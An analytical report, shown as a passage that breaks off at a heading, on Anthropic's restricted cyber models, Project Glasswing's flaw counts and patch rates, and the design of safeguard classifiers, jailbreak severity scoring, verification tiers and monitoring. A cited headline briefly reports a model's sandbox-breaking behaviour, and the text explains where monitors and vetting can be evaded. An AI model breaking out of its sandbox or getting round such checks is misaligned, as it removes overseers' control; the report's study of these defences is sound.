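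The sceptics were therefore probably right that tools from outside Anthropic could also find flaws, but wrong to conclude that the model was nothing special. Their point also partly supports the restriction. Fort notes that defenders need to find and repair flaws reliably far more often than they need a finished exploit. If so, a defender without Mythos Preview could do much of the job with cheaper tools, while an attacker without it would lack help building working exploits, which was the hardest capability to get elsewhere. This argument is limited because a working exploit is also the best proof that a flaw is real, and maintainers with too many reports need such proof.

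### Was computing power the real reason?

Some critics suspected that Anthropic limited access because it lacked the computers to serve everyone. In *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, Lee (2026) wrote for Bloomberg that this accusation grew louder as Anthropic's services became unreliable and outside analysts questioned how large the advance was. Anthropic said its only motive was safety, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said withholding the model had hurt the company commercially.

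Anthropic was short of computing in early 2026 because demand had grown much faster than it had planned for. But it could have responded by raising prices, limiting how much each customer used, or selling to the highest bidder. The shortage did not require it to give away $100 million of computing or to choose customers by how much important software they maintain. The shortage could still have made the decision to limit access easier, because Anthropic gave up fewer sales than it would have with spare computers. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much this mattered.

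A related complaint is that the warning was good advertising. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies, pointed out in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that the world had not ended when Anthropic began selling a version with added safeguards two months later. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* was also sympathetic to people who regard such warnings as scare-mongering for marketing. But Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to release models of this class once it had better safeguards, so the June release was consistent with what it had said. The lack of a disaster in those two months is weak evidence that the warning was exaggerated, because attackers did not have open access to the model.

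Anthropic did benefit from the publicity, which is a reason to check its warning more closely. AISI's tests and Epoch AI's comparison were partial checks, and both supported the central claim about attacks and exploits. Neither showed whether two months, or any other period, was the right length for the restriction.

### The two designs compared

| | Trusted Access for Cyber | Project Glasswing at launch |
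|---|---|---|
| Who decides | OpenAI, partly through automatic checks | Anthropic, by choosing whom to invite |
| On what proof | Identity, plus evidence of security work for the higher levels | A role in building or maintaining critical software |
| How many | Thousands of people and hundreds of teams planned; far fewer at the top level | About 50 organisations |
| What they get | Fewer refusals from a model with roughly the public version's skill | A model with more skill than any on public sale |
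| Monitoring | Classifiers, which still block some requests; possible limits where OpenAI cannot see the use | Classifiers that record misuse but block nothing |
| Likelier error | Admitting an attacker | Leaving out a defender who would have fixed important flaws |

OpenAI's thousands of approved users and Anthropic's 50 invited partners are not directly comparable. Most of OpenAI's users got the ordinary model with fewer refusals, and the company was much more selective with GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.5-Cyber. Anthropic also had more reason to keep its list short, because a criminal inside a Glasswing member would have had abilities that were not on sale anywhere, while a criminal OpenAI approved by mistake would have been saved the effort of finding a jailbreak.

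Anthropic's short list of partners can still cover a lot of software, because Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation are responsible for most of the world's operating systems and browsers. It helps much less with software that a hospital or a small manufacturer wrote for itself, because no partner has a reason to search that software for flaws. OpenAI's programme could reach such organisations if they had staff who knew how to use it.

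Anthropic also had more discretion over who got access. OpenAI told organisations what they had to prove to pass its identity check, while Anthropic published no test that would earn an organisation an invitation in April. Open-source maintainers could, however, apply through a separate programme. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks got a tool that many of their competitors could not buy. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work, which would reduce suspicion of favouritism, but it did not set a date.

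The two designs later became more alike. In October 2026 Anthropic opened an expanded Cyber Verification Program, which has three levels and accepts applications from security professionals. Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into the level called Specialized Access.

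## April to November 2026: what defenders found and how much they fixed

On 22 May 2026, six weeks after Project Glasswing began, Anthropic reported that it and its roughly 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. On 6 October, it reported that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. The two totals count different things, so comparing them doesn't show how much discoveries rose.

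### What the two totals count

The May total covers only the two most serious grades. Anthropic wrote that most partners had each found hundreds of such flaws, and that several were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic did not say who had confirmed or graded the 10,000 flaws. Presumably the partners did, since they were mostly searching their own code. Outsiders could not check because the details were still secret.

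The October total includes flaws of every severity. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), it comes from survey data in 33 reports, and the organisations sorted their findings in different ways. "Verified" probably meant something slightly different at each of them. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 flaws between April and October. Of the roughly 135,000 flaws in total, more than 33,000, or about a quarter, have so far been rated high or critical.

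CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only a limited number of partners answered the survey. Glasswing had about 200 members after its June expansion, or six for every survey report, so the multiplier is reasonable if the members who didn't answer found as much as those who did. They may have found less, because members with a lot to show had more reason to answer, and those who joined in June had only a few weeks before the period ended.

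Fewer than half of the organisations said how many flaws they had patched, often because repairs were still under way. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports more than 9,300 patches so far, about 7% of all the flaws, which is a minimum because the reporting is incomplete. If the organisations that reported patches held half of the flaws, they would have fixed about 14% of theirs by October, or very roughly 2% to 4% a month. That is closer to the slow rate of 1% in the earlier lead-time formula than to the fast rate of 10%.

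### From candidate to patch

Anthropic's scans of open-source software are easier to follow because the company publishes a count for each stage. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had searched more than 1,000 projects and reported 23,019 suspected flaws, rating 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. One of six outside security firms, or occasionally Anthropic, then tried to reproduce each suspected flaw, reassessed its severity, looked for an existing fix and wrote a report for the maintainers.

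| Stage reached by 22 May | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reports a candidate | 6,202 |
| A security firm or Anthropic checks it | 1,752 |
| The check confirms a real flaw | 1,587 |
| The check also confirms the severity | 1,094 |
| Anthropic reports it to the maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers patch it | 75 |
| A public advisory appears | 65 |

About 91% of the checked candidates were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had rated them. From this, Anthropic estimated that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would prove serious. That estimate assumes the firms did not check the most convincing candidates first. The 530 also include some unchecked flaws, because some maintainers had asked for raw findings. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

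One of the patched flaws was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that would have let an attacker forge the digital certificates that prove a website is genuine, so a fake bank site, for example, would have looked legitimate to a customer.

### Did maintainers fix fewer than 1%?

Several critics focused on the low number of patches. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) counted 97 fixes among the 1,596 flaws of all severities that Anthropic had reported to maintainers by 22 May.

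That is about 6%. The figure drops below 1% only if the total includes every candidate, most of which maintainers had never heard of. The smaller percentage fairly describes how little of the model's output had led to safer software by then, but it doesn't measure how well maintainers respond to reports.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low count. Maintainers usually have 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it, and most were still early in that period. Some projects fix flaws without announcing it. Many maintainers had more reports than they could handle. The first reason now applies much less to the flaws reported in spring.

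Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, has followed the numbers since April. Anthropic publishes them in two places: a dashboard of totals, and a ledger with an entry for each finding. For *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Garrity compared them in September and found that they disagreed. The dashboard gave 421 flaws as patched, while the ledger marked only 202 as fixed. By 2 November the ledger's number had risen to 217, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Here are the shares that result from each way of counting:

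| Date and source of the count | Fixed | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May, dashboard | 97 | 23,019 candidates | 0.4% |
| 22 May, dashboard | 97 | 1,596 reported flaws | 6.1% |
| 22 May, Anthropic's update | 75 | 530 reported high or critical flaws | 14.2% |
| September, ledger | 202 | 26,153 candidates | 0.8% |
| September, dashboard | 421 | 26,153 candidates | 1.6% |
| 2 November, ledger | 217 | 37,966 candidates | 0.6% |
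| 2 November, ledger | 217 | 5,083 reported flaws | 4.3% |

The ledger almost certainly undercounts repairs. Garrity's list has 442 published flaws attributable to Anthropic, twice the number marked as fixed in the ledger, and Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally and in bulk. But even the higher September figure is small compared with the number of candidates, and the model added nearly 12,000 more candidates between September and November. The gap between finding and fixing has been growing on all of these measures.

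The number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to more than 1,600 in two months, which mainly shows that Anthropic had been counting some bugs more than once. The glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as an entry that describes the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Entries that repeat somebody else's discovery are classed as "withdrawn", a category that also covers several other kinds of entry and had 419 in total. Garrity also cites the rise in duplicates as a sign that other people find and fix the flaws while Anthropic withholds them, but that is probably a misreading.

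Anthropic can report a "true positive rate" of 94.2% despite so many duplicates because, according to the glossary, a finding counts as true even if it is a duplicate or the maintainers decide not to fix it. The rate covers only findings that an outside firm has reviewed. It measures how often those findings are real bugs, rather than how many separate problems need a repair. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable guide to impact, though a slow one.

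The severity ratings look less reliable than the early announcements suggested. Among flaws in the ledger rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. Maintainers are better than a model at judging whether an attacker can reach a piece of code in normal use, but they may also play down flaws in their own work, so the right number could lie in between.

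### The checking moves to maintainers

By 8 October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them. The company named human checking as its bottleneck in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). In May, some maintainers had already asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. High- and critical-severity flaws then took two weeks to patch on average.

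Anthropic's OSS Scanner is a free service that regularly searches the code of any open-source project that signs up. The project's maintainers get the findings and check them themselves. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a trial in which testers reviewed 97 findings that the scanner had rated high or critical. They judged that 85 were good enough to report, 11 were duplicates and one was wrong.

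Curl's maintainers had a much worse experience. Daniel Stenberg received 45 reports and had looked at 34 of them by early November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, six were real but of low severity, and nine still awaited a verdict. Other tools had already searched curl heavily, so false alarms make up more of a scanner's output there. A tester might also accept a report of a real bug that no attacker could use, while the maintainer has to read the report and may reject it.

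Anthropic has also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports directly to maintainers who asked for all of them at once. This gets warnings out sooner, and a well-staffed project may prefer it. But in a project with one volunteer, that person has to work through the backlog of unverified reports instead of Anthropic.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, in the form of credits for using Claude. Many Glasswing partners already have the model write patches, and the credits might help maintainers do the same. But someone who understands the program has to decide whether a patch is safe, and the credits do not pay for that person's time.

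Partners at first shared findings only with each other. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that they were later allowed to warn other security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers and the press, as long as they follow normal responsible disclosure practices. This matters most for flaws in shared components, which usually affect others besides the partner who finds them.

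### Firefox and other code that its owners repair

People fix flaws much faster when they find them in their own code. Mozilla credited Mythos Preview with finding 271 flaws, all in one version of its browser, Firefox 150. Mozilla had found less than a tenth as many in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

Mozilla could skip most of the steps that slow down open-source disclosure because its engineers could assess a report, change the code and test the result without waiting for a reply from anyone outside. Firefox normally updates itself, so most users get a fix without doing anything. However, the figure of 271 covers only flaws that Mozilla had already fixed and does not include findings that were still waiting. The comparison with Firefox 148 is also loose, since by the second round Mozilla had more practice at this kind of search and may have used more computing power.

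Mozilla kept looking for bugs with later models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* quotes Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, who said that each round had left fewer and subtler bugs, yet Mythos 5.2 found them at roughly twice the rate of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic published the comment to promote the new model, but it suggests that easy flaws in a single program do become scarcer with repeated searches. The later models also kept finding flaws that earlier ones had missed, so Mozilla's work with Mythos Preview in April can't have removed every flaw that an attacker would find with a stronger model.

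Companies that used a publicly available model on their own code had similar success. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning tool, used it with Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Over a longer period, open-source maintainers patched 97 of the flaws that the much stronger Mythos Preview had found for them. Anthropic attributed the difference largely to businesses fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. It did not say how serious the 2,100 flaws were, so they may also have been easier to fix.

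More patches also mean more work for whoever installs them. One release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times the usual number of patches, and Microsoft expected its monthly patch count to keep growing for some time. Neither figure shows how many customers had installed the patches, and Anthropic's dashboard has no category for installation.

### What restricted models add

Companies can fix thousands of flaws with a public model, and Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery test partly shows what the restricted one adds. A CVE number is the standard catalogue number for a publicly known flaw, and the test measures how many of 1,829 such flaws a model can find again. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards switched off, found 81.3%.

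Mythos found about 150 more flaws than Opus. The difference looks larger when measured by the flaws each model missed, which was around 340 for Opus and around 190 for Mythos, or 44% fewer. The number missed probably matters more to a defender trying to fix a program's flaws before attackers find them. An attacker needs only one flaw, and a model that finds 81.3% of them provides plenty to choose from.

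Known flaws make a test easy to score, but the models' training data may have included descriptions of them. If so, both scores could be too high, and the gap could be different for undiscovered flaws. Help Net Security also reports an unnamed security firm's finding that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found were missed by all the other leading models the firm tried. This result is more relevant because the bugs were new discoveries, but a full comparison would also need the number of bugs that the other models found and Mythos missed.

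Ordinary customers also do not get Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company's public models have conservative safeguards that block most cyber work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) notes that customers can still use those models to review code, patch known problems and look for flaws in source code they own. A company checking its own software can therefore do much of the work with a public model. The restricted model adds the most value over a public model in finding the hardest flaws, proving that a flaw is exploitable, and checking programs that others have already searched thoroughly.

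### Has Glasswing made anyone safer?

Two days after the total of 129,000 came out, Anthropic's *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* (2026) stated, "We haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk." Finding flaws had become easier than ever, but the rest of the work had not kept up.

VulnCheck found that attackers had used two of the 442 flaws on Garrity's list. Garrity takes this as evidence that the flaws were never very useful to attackers and that Anthropic exaggerated the threat. But so few attacks would also be expected if the programme were working, since Anthropic told maintainers first and the public usually learned of a flaw when its patch was released. Garrity also notes that the 442 are only about 0.5% of all the flaws catalogued in 2026, but his list covers only those attributable to Anthropic. It can miss flaws that partners find in their own products with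 Mythos, because the public record need not mention Anthropic, and flaws in companies' internal systems, which often get no public record.

Nobody has compared Glasswing's members with similar organisations that lacked Mythos. A simple comparison would be misleading, because Anthropic chose the members for the importance of their software, and many are rich companies with large security teams that would have found and fixed many flaws without it. The organisations that joined in June could have been a rough comparison group for those that started in April if both had recorded their flaws and repairs in the same way beforehand, but the survey shows that they did not use a common method.

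Prevented attacks are even harder to count. Anthropic gives one example from a partner bank, where Mythos Preview helped to stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after someone had broken into a customer's email and made fake phone calls. That fraud was already in progress, but when a company patches a flaw before anyone attacks it, no one can tell whether an attacker would ever have found it. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, judges in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* that AI's best results in cyber defence still come from pilots and controlled settings.

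### PHP: from discovery to attack

The PHP flaws of October 2026 are a useful contrast because people could observe what happened after the patch. Calif and Wiz found them with OpenAI and Google models, not Mythos, so Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos could not have kept the flaws secret or given PHP's developers lead time. It is unclear whether either firm had versions that refuse fewer requests than the ones ordinary customers get.

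Wiz reported its findings only 13 days after Calif. The two teams had searched the same code with similar models and found the same problem, and an attacker with such a model might have found it too. The risk that an attacker will find a confirmed flaw grows the longer it waits in Anthropic's queue. Garrity found 18 flaws in the ledger that someone else had found and patched before Anthropic reported them, so the overlap did no harm in those cases.

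The two PHP flaws led ministries, hospitals and banks to take websites offline, but none of the tens of thousands of Glasswing findings is known to have had that effect. The number of flaws a programme finds is therefore a poor guide to how much danger it has removed, because fixing one flaw can remove more danger than fixing thousands of others.

PHP's developers also had less control over the timing than the disclosure plan assumed. The leak and the first recorded attempted attack both came before the patch, and successful attacks followed within days. In early November, 63% of the servers that researchers could measure were still vulnerable, even though the patch was front-page news and governments were telling people to install it. A patch for a little-known library that Mythos searched gets no such publicity, so users will probably install it even more slowly, unless the software updates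 itself, as Firefox does.

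## June 2026: one model released with and without safeguards

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went on sale to everyone, with safeguards that block its strongest cyber and biology abilities. Claude Mythos 5 has the cyber safeguards lifted, and at first only members of Project Glasswing could use it. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for either version, less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

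Earlier that month, Anthropic had said that making cyber safeguards both strong and precise was a major challenge. Fable 5's safeguards were strong but not precise. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell a defender's request from an attacker's, so it blocked most advanced security work for all public users while letting them use the model for programming, office work and other tasks. In the month before the release, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards.

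### What happens to a request

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 describes two stages of screening. A probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity, checks all traffic and passes on whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A safety classifier then examines that smaller share, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. The classifier is also a language model, so running it on every request would presumably take much more computing power.

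To train the classifier, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges about cyberattacks and added attacks generated by automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks that a model carries out by itself, since these make large-scale abuse possible.

When a request is blocked on most of Anthropic's services, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, and the user sees a notice. At launch, the same fallback applied to most questions about biology and chemistry, and to suspected distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities.

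Because of the fallback, Fable is only about as good as Opus 4.8 at security tasks. CyberScoop quotes the Opus 4.8 system card's description of the model as "generally much less capable than Mythos Preview", but adds that its security skills are still impressive. Someone who triggers the classifier therefore still gets some help, although Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards. Anthropic also tested Fable 5 with the fallback turned off, so that blocked requests got no answer. Fable 5 then made no progress on any of the cyberattack tasks, but nobody in that test was trying to get past the safeguards.

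Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* explains that a customer who asks Fable 5 to look for flaws gets an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. If Fable 5 finds a flaw during an ordinary code review, the classifier probably won't be triggered.

Anthropic's early data showed that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but many users still complained. The blogger thezvi replied in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic was never going to sell Mythos 5 to the public, so without the safeguards these users would have had Opus 4.8 all the time instead of 5% of the time. This is a good answer for most people, but not for security professionals, whose work may trigger the classifier all day.

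The safeguards also affect work unrelated to security. Anthropic published scores for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 side by side, and *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that Fable lost 5.1 percentage points on a test of general computer tasks because of its cyber safeguards. The gap was smaller on a scientific computing test that Anthropic reported for version 5.2, where Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%.

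### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately set the classifier to block many requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, so the classifier will still block a harmful request that looks slightly safer than it is. The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier Claude model.

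In July, Anthropic published the four categories that its cyber classifiers try to tell apart:

| Category | Examples | Fable 5's treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better identify trustworthy users |
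| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find, listing systems that are visible on the internet | Allow in principle, but block a large share as part of the safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, and treat any block as a false positive |

The categories don't separate attackers' tools from defenders' tools. For example, defenders regularly practise hiding from security software to check whether their own alarms work. Anthropic prohibits help with this because it thinks such help benefits attackers far more than defenders.

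The classifiers also don't follow the categories exactly. Anthropic listed the study of malware as benign in July, but in October it warned that its public models might still interrupt such work.

### Why most blocked requests are harmless

A classifier that rarely makes mistakes can still block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose people send 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.1% are harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. (These numbers are invented.)

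Of the 1,000 harmful requests, the classifier blocks 990 and misses 10. Of the 999,000 harmless ones, it blocks 49,950. Only 990 of the 50,940 blocked requests, or 1.9%, are harmful, because harmless requests are so much more common.

Here is the same example with other settings:

| Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful share of all blocks |
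|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 10 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 95% | 2% | 50 | 19,980 | 4.5% |
| 90% | 1% | 100 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 99% | 2% | 10 | 19,980 | 4.7% |

A developer can always loosen a classifier. If it caught 95% of harmful requests instead of 99%, and flagged 2% of harmless ones instead of 5%, it would spare 29,970 harmless requests and let through another 40 harmful ones, a ratio of about 750 to 1. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the 40 requests would lead to. Most would probably cause no harm, but one that helped somebody shut down a hospital would outweigh interrupting a great many programmers. Fallback also makes the stricter setting less disruptive, because a programmer whose request is flagged gets a weaker answer instead of none.

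A more accurate classifier avoids this trade-off. The one in the table's last row blocks 60% fewer harmless requests than the one in the first row and misses no more harmful ones.

Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions includes every session in which the safeguards triggered, rightly or wrongly, so it differs from the 5% in this example. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK treated Anthropic's figure as a false-positive rate and reported seeing far more blocks of legitimate security requests. If harmful use is rare, nearly all blocks are false positives, and Anthropic's figure is close to the false-positive rate. But it is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about security, so a security team should expect a much higher rate.

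### How serious is a jailbreak?

The safety margin also limits the damage from some jailbreaks. Besides narrow and universal jailbreaks, Anthropic recognises minor ones, which unblock only requests within the margin that are probably harmless anyway.

Before the launch, outside testers in a programme that paid for successful reports spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks it probably can't rule out universal jailbreaks, so it tries to make finding one slow and expensive enough that it can spot the attempt first.

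Developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. The problem became urgent within days of the launch, when a report of a bypass by Amazon researchers led the US government to impose export controls on both models. Anthropic considered the bypass minor. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported behaviour in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming.

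With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, Anthropic then began drafting a severity scale. It scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works for one flaw or a narrow set of targets | It works for many targets and kinds of attack |
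| Ease of weaponisation | An attack still takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

The four scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Reviewers can't lower the calculated level, but they can raise it if they think it understates the danger, for instance because the jailbreak has exposed a serious unknown flaw in widely used software.

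Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a popular logging program that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would get CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

Measuring a jailbreak against what attackers can already do is sensible, but it means that a developer who releases a strong model with weak safeguards lowers the severity rating for jailbreaks of other developers' models. A company scoring its own product also has an interest in a low result. The rule against lowering the level helps only a little, because somebody still has to judge each of the four scores.

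### What versions 5.1 and 5.2 opened up

Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, lets anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code. It still blocks penetration testing, writing exploits, and searching compiled programs for flaws. Anthropic considers the last more typical of attackers, because defenders usually have the source code of their own software.

The test results at the time supported this split. Mythos 5.1 was about as good at finding flaws as Claude Opus 5, a cheaper model that the public could already use to search source code, but it was much better at exploiting them. In one test on open-source projects, Mythos 5.1 found a flaw in 78.7% of attempts and Opus 5 in 79.4%, but Mythos 5.1 gained full control over the program's behaviour on 17 targets and Opus 5 on only four. In the Firefox test, Mythos 5.1 wrote a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Opus 5.

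This argument is weaker for version 5.2. On the CVE Rediscovery test, Mythos 5.1 found 78.3% of the known flaws, about 11 percentage points less than Mythos 5.2. If Fable 5.2 lets people search source code as freely as Fable 5.1 did, it may help attackers find flaws that other public models miss.

The distinction between source code and compiled programs also does little to protect open-source software, since attackers can download the source code too, including the PHP code that contained the flaws.

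The number of blocks fell with each version. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that with version 5.1 some users could see roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. One company founder told Axios that users had wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. Fable 5.1 was still more likely than Opus 5 to block a request, because Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for the stronger model.

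Version 5.2 followed on 9 November. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic's early testing found about 55% fewer blocks overall than with version 5.1, and about 60% fewer in cybersecurity. At best, a user who got both cybersecurity reductions would have gone from 100 blocks to 40 and then to 16, but the first reduction applied only to some users.

Part of the drop in September came from allowing a task that Anthropic had previously blocked, and that part is not evidence of the classifier's accuracy. For version 5.2, Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which would mean the classifier got better at telling requests apart. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also announces a price cut for both models, to $8 and $40 per million tokens.

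### The Cyber Verification Program

People whose work Fable still blocks can apply to the Cyber Verification Program. Until October it had a single level and reduced the safeguards only on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. Since 6 October it has had three, all of which include Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
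|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and bank transfers, to test them |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
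| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

In April, only about 50 organisations, all chosen by Anthropic, had Mythos Preview. Now an independent researcher with a paid account can get Mythos by showing an identity document, describing their work and accepting the terms. This version still blocks exploit development, so access to Mythos no longer includes all of its abilities.

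Red Team Access requires more evidence. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or recent credit for discovering a catalogued flaw. A small firm without either must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with certificates in offensive security, and supply a recent client reference, contract or test report. Its staff need background checks and must work on devices the firm controls.

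An in-house team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. OpenAI had said that a request does not show whether this permission was given. Anthropic asks the customer to promise that it was, which gives Anthropic grounds to expel a customer who lied but does not stop an unauthorised attack.

At every level, Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data, attacks that knock services offline, physical damage and election interference. It is more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and about places where someone could force an organisation to hand over its access. The US government helps review applications for Specialized Access.

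The base-rate example shows why vetted users should get a looser classifier. Suppose vetting cuts the harmful share of requests from 0.1% to 0.01%. The same classifier would then block about 500 harmless requests for each harmful one, instead of 50. But a harmful request from a vetted user could do more damage because the user has a stronger tool. That is a good reason to limit the number of users and require secure logins. From 15 December, even Defense Access will require a phishing-resistant login.

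Approval covers only work on an organisation's own software and systems, and independent research into flaws in other people's systems under the usual disclosure rules. A security firm that wants to use Mythos for clients must apply separately for each service.

### Access through a product

Since 21 August, companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to use Mythos through the code-scanning product Claude Security, without joining the programme. The customer chooses the code for Mythos to search and gets a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes. A person must approve every patch.

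Anthropic argues that the greatest risk comes from letting users talk to a model directly, because they can try to steer it. Claude Security customers cannot ask Mythos for an exploit. A different model helps them put fixes in place, unless the customer already has access to Mythos. This resembles the testing service that IAPS suggested in 2025, which would also have given clients no direct access to the model.

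Other security companies are building similar products on Mythos. Anthropic accepts applications for defensive tools whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for tools that let customers write their own prompts.

Attackers can still misuse the results, since a list of flaws shows them where to look. But they would have to write the exploits some other way, and exploit writing is where Mythos has had the clearest lead. The products are also less flexible than the model. For example, a scanner can't help an analyst investigate a suspicious login, which would need a separate product.

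### Monitoring and privacy

Some misuse is visible only across many requests. Each request in an espionage campaign may look like ordinary programming, and a stolen employee login may stand out only because its use has changed. Anthropic therefore began keeping all requests to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, along with the answers, for 30 days. This ended zero data retention for business customers using these models, including those using them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

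According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), employees can't read the stored conversations by default. A small group of reviewers can open a conversation in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags it. Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires keeping it. The company promises not to use the data for training.

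Banks, law firms and drug companies still had difficulty with this, because rules prevent them from handing over some of their documents, even to a company that promises not to look. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that Anthropic designed with more than 100 companies to address this problem. The customer can keep the stored conversations in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans them for signs of serious misuse and sends any warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations.

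Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a security department that chooses this option must find people to handle the warnings. The arrangement should work well against a thief or a dishonest employee, because the customer is the victim and wants to know. It would work badly if the customer were the attacker, since the warnings would go to the people responsible. In that case, Anthropic would have to rely on its vetting and on the classifiers that block requests immediately.

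The system was not yet available when Anthropic released version 5.2. In the meantime, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lets eligible members of the Cyber Verification Program keep zero data retention if they already have it. Anthropic therefore can't search those customers' past requests for patterns, although it introduced 30-day storage because it thought such searches were necessary. These are probably among the customers it trusts most, but if someone used a stolen login from one of them, Anthropic would find it harder to notice.

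### How OpenAI and Google compare

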